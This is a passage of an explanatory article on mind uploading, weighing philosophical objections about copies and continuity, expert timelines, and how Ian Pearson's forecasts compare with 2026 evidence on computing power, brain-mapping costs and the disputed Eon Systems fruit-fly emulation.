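The neurologist Steven Novella saw no scientific reason why a machine could not be conscious, but he objected that a conscious copy of a person could still be somebody new. In an essay for The NESS, he called this a problem of "continuity". He argued that people are their brains, including the wiring and activity as well as the information, so a machine loaded with someone's memories might sincerely but wrongly believe it was that person.

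Chalmers shows why it is hard to dismiss the objection that an upload would only be a copy. In his example, a scanner uploads a man named Dave without harming him. There are now two conscious beings, and most people would say that the one with the old body is Dave and the one in the computer is a copy. If the scanner instead destroys the body as it works, the computer ends up with exactly the same thing, and it seems odd that killing the original should turn the copy into Dave.

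Some philosophers accept the odd result and say a person survives as their closest continuation, so whether an upload is that person depends on whether the old body is still around. Others think survival requires only the right connection between earlier and later memories and thoughts, which an upload could have. The essay *Killed by bad philosophy* argues that survival depends on the pattern of the brain's circuits. It imagines people a century from now asking why their grandparents chose to die when the technology existed to preserve that pattern, which held all their memories, skills and personality.

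But two computers can hold the same pattern, as in Pearson's warning about household robots, and if the two copies go on to live separate lives, they are not one person. Chalmers leans towards thinking that memory and psychology matter more than the living brain, but he is unsure and "would hesitate before undergoing destructive uploading".

In the same essay, Novella proposed a way that a person might still move from a living brain to an artificial one, based on how the brain's two hemispheres work together. Doctors can put one hemisphere to sleep with a drug, and the patient stays awake and aware, losing only the abilities that depend on the sleeping side. Thick bundles of nerve fibres join the two halves so closely that people normally experience a single mind. Novella suggested connecting an artificial brain to the living one in the same way, as a kind of third hemisphere.

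At first the person would just learn faster and remember more. Meanwhile the artificial brain would observe the living one and gradually build its own version of each function and memory. After some years the living brain might account for only 0.1 per cent of the whole, and the person would hardly notice its death. Pearson described a similar gradual migration in 2018, in which the living brain's share was 1 per cent. In Novella's version, unlike Pearson's, the machine would learn the person's old memories while the brain was still alive. Novella gave few details of how, beyond saying that fairly simple mapping methods might be enough.

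Novella may not escape his own objection. The artificial brain duplicates each function, and only the duplicates remain when the living brain dies. He would answer that by then they are part of the person, just as the right hemisphere is. But a patient's right hemisphere was part of the patient from birth and did not start out as a copy of the left.

He also imagined the person staying awake in the artificial half while the living half slept. Someone who had done that every night for years might feel sure of surviving the final switch, though a perfect copy would feel equally sure. Chalmers's thought experiment gives Pearson only limited support, because it replaces each neuron with a device that does the same job, whereas Pearson's customers mostly add computing power beside the neurons they already have.

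### Scientists who expect it, but later

Novella was also fairly optimistic about timing, though at least a little more cautious than Pearson. He expected something like his merger in the second half of this century or early in the next. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano also believes uploading is possible, since no law of physics forbids it, but thinks it "may be centuries" before anyone works out the details (quoted in SelfAwarePatterns, *Michael Graziano on mind uploading*, 2019).

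Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception, gave a similar answer to a 15-year-old reader in Georgia Tech's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025). He fully expects mind uploading to happen one day, but wrote that "as of today, we're nowhere close". He thinks a complete map of the human brain may be possible in a few decades, but a simulation would also have to include the way every neuron keeps adjusting how it works. He says nobody knows whether it would have to go down to the level of molecules.

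Rahnev described two easier routes. If scientists knew how the brain computes, they could build only the essential parts, much as a carmaker who understands engines does not need to scan an old car. They are very far from knowing that. The other route is to replace the brain's 86 billion neurons one by one, as in Chalmers's thought experiment, but scientists cannot yet replace even one.

He called two forecasts for uploading, 2045 and the end of the century, "probably too optimistic". He would be shocked if it worked within 100 years, which puts his earliest likely date about 75 years after Pearson's, but he thought it might happen within 200. He called only the research funding certain, because many billionaires seem happy to pay for a chance to live forever.

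## How the forecast stands against the evidence in 2026

Nobody will know for another 24 years whether Pearson's 2050 date was right, but he also dated some of the steps towards it, and most of those dates have passed.

### Machines that think

Pearson expected computers to be "more intelligent and creative than man in 2015", according to the Daily Telegraph report that MikeRose summarised in 1997. Computers had not reached that level by 2015. They could beat anyone at chess and recognise objects in photographs, but none could hold a long conversation or write a competent essay. In late 2026, AI models do both easily. They also write large programs with little help and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Pearson was roughly ten years early, a fairly small error for a forecast made 18 years ahead.

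Pearson predicted in 2005 that a conscious computer with superhuman intelligence would exist before 2020. He was wrong about the intelligence by several years, since the best programs of 2019 were superhuman only at Go and a few other narrow tasks. His claim about consciousness is harder to judge because scientists have no agreed way to measure it. Caitlin Lienkaemper, who studies the mathematics of brains at MIT, makes this point in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* She adds that a theory that worked for human brains might not hold for machines. A chatbot's claim to be conscious is weak evidence, because it learned to talk from text by people who often describe their feelings.

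Pearson wrote in 2018 that no digital neural network could be conscious. Today's leading AI models are digital neural networks, so by his own standard they are not the conscious machines he forecast for 2020, however brilliant they may be.

### Reading and writing thoughts

According to MikeRose's summary, Pearson also expected machines to "read what the brain is thinking" by 2025 and to pass knowledge straight to it, so nobody would need to learn things the slow way. Neither prediction has come true as he put it, though the first is closer.

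According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the best-established implant for recording single neurons in people is a grid of 96 stiff electrodes that surgeons press into the surface of the brain. It can keep working for years, but researchers can usually tell apart the signals of well under 150 neurons. A newer probe has followed about 100 at once, for 10 to 20 minutes during surgery. The brain has 86 billion neurons, so even 150 is one in 570 million.

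Brain implants can be useful if their electrodes are in the right place. People with paralysis have used them to move cursors and artificial limbs, and those with implants in the region that controls the mouth have spoken through a computer. These devices read what someone is trying to do or say, but nobody has used one to read out a person's memories. Electrodes can also stimulate the brain to make people feel a touch or see spots of light, but they cannot add a language or a set of facts to anyone's memory.

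Researchers can watch far more neurons in mice, about a million at a time, or 1 per cent of the brain. They alter the animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then watch them through a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues say the method is not currently viable in humans, and even in mice the light scatters too much to show single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep.

### The 85 per cent figure

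IFLScience repeated Pearson's claim to be right 85 per cent of the time when forecasting 10 to 15 years ahead, but did not say who had checked this. No independent check of the figure seems to exist. BT had claimed 80 to 90 per cent accuracy for its first technology timeline, from the early 1990s, apparently by its own count. That claim appears in the company's announcement of the 2005 edition, reposted as *BT’s Technology Timeline predicts what the next 50 years hold* (2005). Pearson's figure is the middle of BT's range and may come from it.

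The nearest thing to an outside check is Cerillion's *Back to the Future* (2025), a blog post by a telecoms software company. It returned to a list of forecasts that Pearson and Peter Cochrane published in January 1995, and looked closely at nine of them. Four had dates 10 to 15 years ahead:

- ordinary-language conversation with a home information system (2005)
- many scattered people sharing a virtual space (2005)
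- telephone-quality sound at very low data rates (2008)
- a single personal number for all of someone's phones and accounts (2009)

Only the shared virtual space arrived on time, and that depends on counting Second Life, an online world without headsets. Cerillion picked the examples, so one in four is not a measure of Pearson's overall accuracy. Cerillion also credited the list with several successes, including widespread online shopping and electronic addiction. The clearest success among the nine was the forecast of supercomputer speed. A supercomputer passed 10 teraflops, or 10 trillion arithmetic operations a second, in 2001, three years earlier than predicted.

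Pearson's forecast of a conscious computer was for just under 15 years ahead, so it counts as one of his misses. One miss is compatible with being right 85 per cent of the time, but a forecaster could reach that figure with many safe predictions about shopping and telephones and still be unreliable about minds.

### The PlayStation sum

Pearson's comparison between games consoles and brains is easier to check, because Sony published speeds for its consoles. In May 2005 it announced 2 teraflops for the PlayStation 3. If that was 1 per cent of a brain's power, a whole brain would run at 200 teraflops. The PlayStation 5 went on sale in November 2020 with 10.28 teraflops, about 5 per cent of that. According to BetaNews, Pearson had expected the console to be "as powerful as the human brain".

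Pearson may have had a smaller number in mind, because the 35-fold improvement he quoted for the PlayStation 3 matches the gain in its main processor alone. Sony rated that processor at 0.218 teraflops, against 0.0062 for the PlayStation 2's. If 0.218 teraflops was 1 per cent of the brain's computing power, the brain's total would be about 22 teraflops, and the PlayStation 5 reached 47 per cent of that.

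Neither percentage is exact, because Sony counted different things each time. Most of the PlayStation 3's 2 teraflops came from its graphics chip, and the total included circuits that could do only fixed drawing tasks. The PlayStation 5's figure covers the programmable part of its graphics chip, which can do general arithmetic. The second calculation compares a main processor with a graphics chip. The real improvement was probably between fivefold and 47-fold. Doubling every 18 months would have given a more than 600-fold improvement over the 14 years between the two consoles.

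Pearson's figure for the brain was also low. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom gave a range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second for emulating a human brain. The bottom of that range is 1,000 teraflops, five times the larger of Pearson's two possible figures. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, does about 10^15 operations a second, though with less precise numbers than a console uses, and newer chips are faster. If the lowest estimate is right, one chip matches the speed needed to emulate a brain, and Pearson was right about speed.

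The highest estimate, 10^30 operations a second, is a million billion times greater. xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s can in theory do 10^20. Reaching 10^30 would take 33 more doublings, or 50 years at 18 months each, which would be in the 2070s. The range is this wide because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, and researchers will not find out by building faster chips.

In the web summary *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a whole human brain would need about 10^19 operations a second. On paper, the xAI cluster is ten times faster than that, and one team has already run a human-scale simulation on 14,000 graphics chips. But the simulation used simplified neurons, and nobody has a map of a real person's brain wiring to load into such a model. The models that Zanichelli and colleagues used to estimate computing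 needs also leave out the lasting changes by which a brain learns, so an emulation built that way could not form new memories.

Memory is a tighter limit than speed. A human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes), and the chips have to keep passing signals to one another. The supercomputer El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator was in 2004, but has only 540 times the memory. Pearson's "timelines" tracked processing power, which was the part of the machine improving fastest.

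### Mapping a brain

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) says that the main barrier to better models is a shortage of good experimental data, "not hardware or algorithms". Much of the missing data is about how neurons connect. Researchers have complete maps of neurons and their connections only for small animals. For larger animals, they have mapped only samples.

| What researchers mapped | Neurons | How much people have checked | Human brain has more neurons by a factor of |
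|---|---|---|---|
| Whole worm (1986) | about 300 | all, traced by hand | 290 million |
| Whole fruit fly brain (2024) | 139,255 | all | 620,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex (2025) | about 120,000 | a small fraction | 720,000 |
| Cubic millimetre of human cortex (2024) | about 16,000 | 104 neurons | 5.4 million |

The fly map took six years and hundreds of scientists, according to the McGovern Institute. Software traced the neurons through thousands of images, and people then spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of a human brain would take about 20 million person-years. That estimate is probably too low, since mammals' neurons are larger and more tangled than a fly's.

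The mouse sample took most of a decade and covers about 0.2 per cent of the animal's brain. It has slightly fewer neurons than the whole fly brain but ten times as many connections, some 523 million. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate for mapping the rest of the mouse brain. Twenty electron microscopes would have to run for about five years, at a cost of $200 million to $300 million, and having people check the tracing would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

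Better software is reducing the cost of checking. Zanichelli and colleagues say the latest AI tools make at most a tenth as many important errors, so checking a piece of mammal brain may soon cost no more than imaging it. They estimate that each finished neuron cost $16,500 for the worm and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping one dead person's brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The at-a-glance summary shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030, which would bring the total to $86 billion. That is still a vast sum, though governments have spent more on other things.

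Researchers at the McGovern Institute expect a complete map of the mouse brain to take another 10 to 15 years. If they are right, that leaves about ten years before Pearson's date of 2050 to go from the mouse's 70 million neurons to the human brain's 86 billion, about 1,200 times as many.

Research on the worm supports Jones's point that a map of connections is not enough. Scientists have had a map of its wiring for 40 years, but Davy Deng, an MIT doctoral student who works on the problem, says nobody has managed to emulate its brain activity. He wants to add the chemistry of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves. The most complete recordings so far captured about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain at once, and half of the worm's neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, so a large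 increase in money and staff could speed up progress.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to produce the right behaviour, from an emulation, which has to produce it through the same internal steps as the brain. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer well but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

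In March 2026 an American company, Eon Systems, released a video of a virtual fruit fly walking, cleaning itself and eating, beside an image of its flickering brain. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that, by Eon's count, the emulation had over 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote "We've uploaded a fruit fly". The posts drew millions of views, according to Carboncopies, a brain emulation organisation.

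The essay *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* explains how the system worked. When the virtual fly touched sugar or gathered dust, the program switched on the matching sensory neurons in a simplified brain model based on the 2024 map. It ran the model for 15 milliseconds, then read a few neurons that Eon's staff had chosen by hand. Those neurons' activity selected a command such as "walk forward" or "groom", which a separate model of the fly's body carried out.

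The body model could already walk. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, but Eon simulated none of these neurons. According to the essay, a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, eat when it found sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Eon admitted in its technical post that the visual activity shown was "somewhat decorative".

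Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and used machine learning to train the combination to walk, which it did, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia research campus thought any random network might do as well. Realistic walking is therefore very weak evidence that the brain model is right.

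Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon and wants uploading to succeed, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence (quoted in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*). Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded to The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay notes that, on that view, the brain model Shiu and others published in 2024 was already a partial upload. That model deserves some credit because it correctly predicted which neurons respond to certain tastes and touches using little more than the wiring.

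### When neuroscientists expect it

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, gives the recent estimate most favorable to Pearson's prediction. It says researchers could fully emulate a fruit fly or a young zebrafish in three to eight years, and a human brain probably in "a few decades". The year 2050 is a little over two decades away, at the early end of that estimate. The estimate draws on the State of Brain Emulation report, whose authors include an Allen Institute scientist and Shiu, who owns shares in Eon. People who work on a technology often know it well but also have reasons to be hopeful about it.

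A broader group is less optimistic. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Thirty-three had published on the physical basis of memory, and the other 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. Response rates were only 12.1 per cent for the first group and 7.3 per cent for the second, even though the researchers paid for answers. The invitation did not mention emulation, so it was less likely to attract enthusiasts for uploading.

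The survey asked respondents to imagine an animal's brain perfectly preserved with chemicals and then extreme cold. They estimated the chance that someone could, in theory, build an emulation from it that reproduced the animal's long-term memories. The median estimate was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other animals of the same species, and 62 per cent if they had recorded that animal's own brain cells.

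On the easier question of whether anyone could recover at least some memories from such a brain, the median answer was 41 per cent. But the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent, so neuroscientists seem to be divided. Those who knew most about memory were not clearly more or less hopeful than the rest.

The median respondent saw an even chance of an emulated worm by about 2045, a mouse by 2065 and a human by 2125, with a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075 and a 90 per cent chance by 2200. These estimates put the chance of meeting Pearson's 2050 date below 10 per cent, even for a single emulation that was not for sale. In August 2005, Neild and Pearson also gave 2075 as the earliest year for an "immortality chip".
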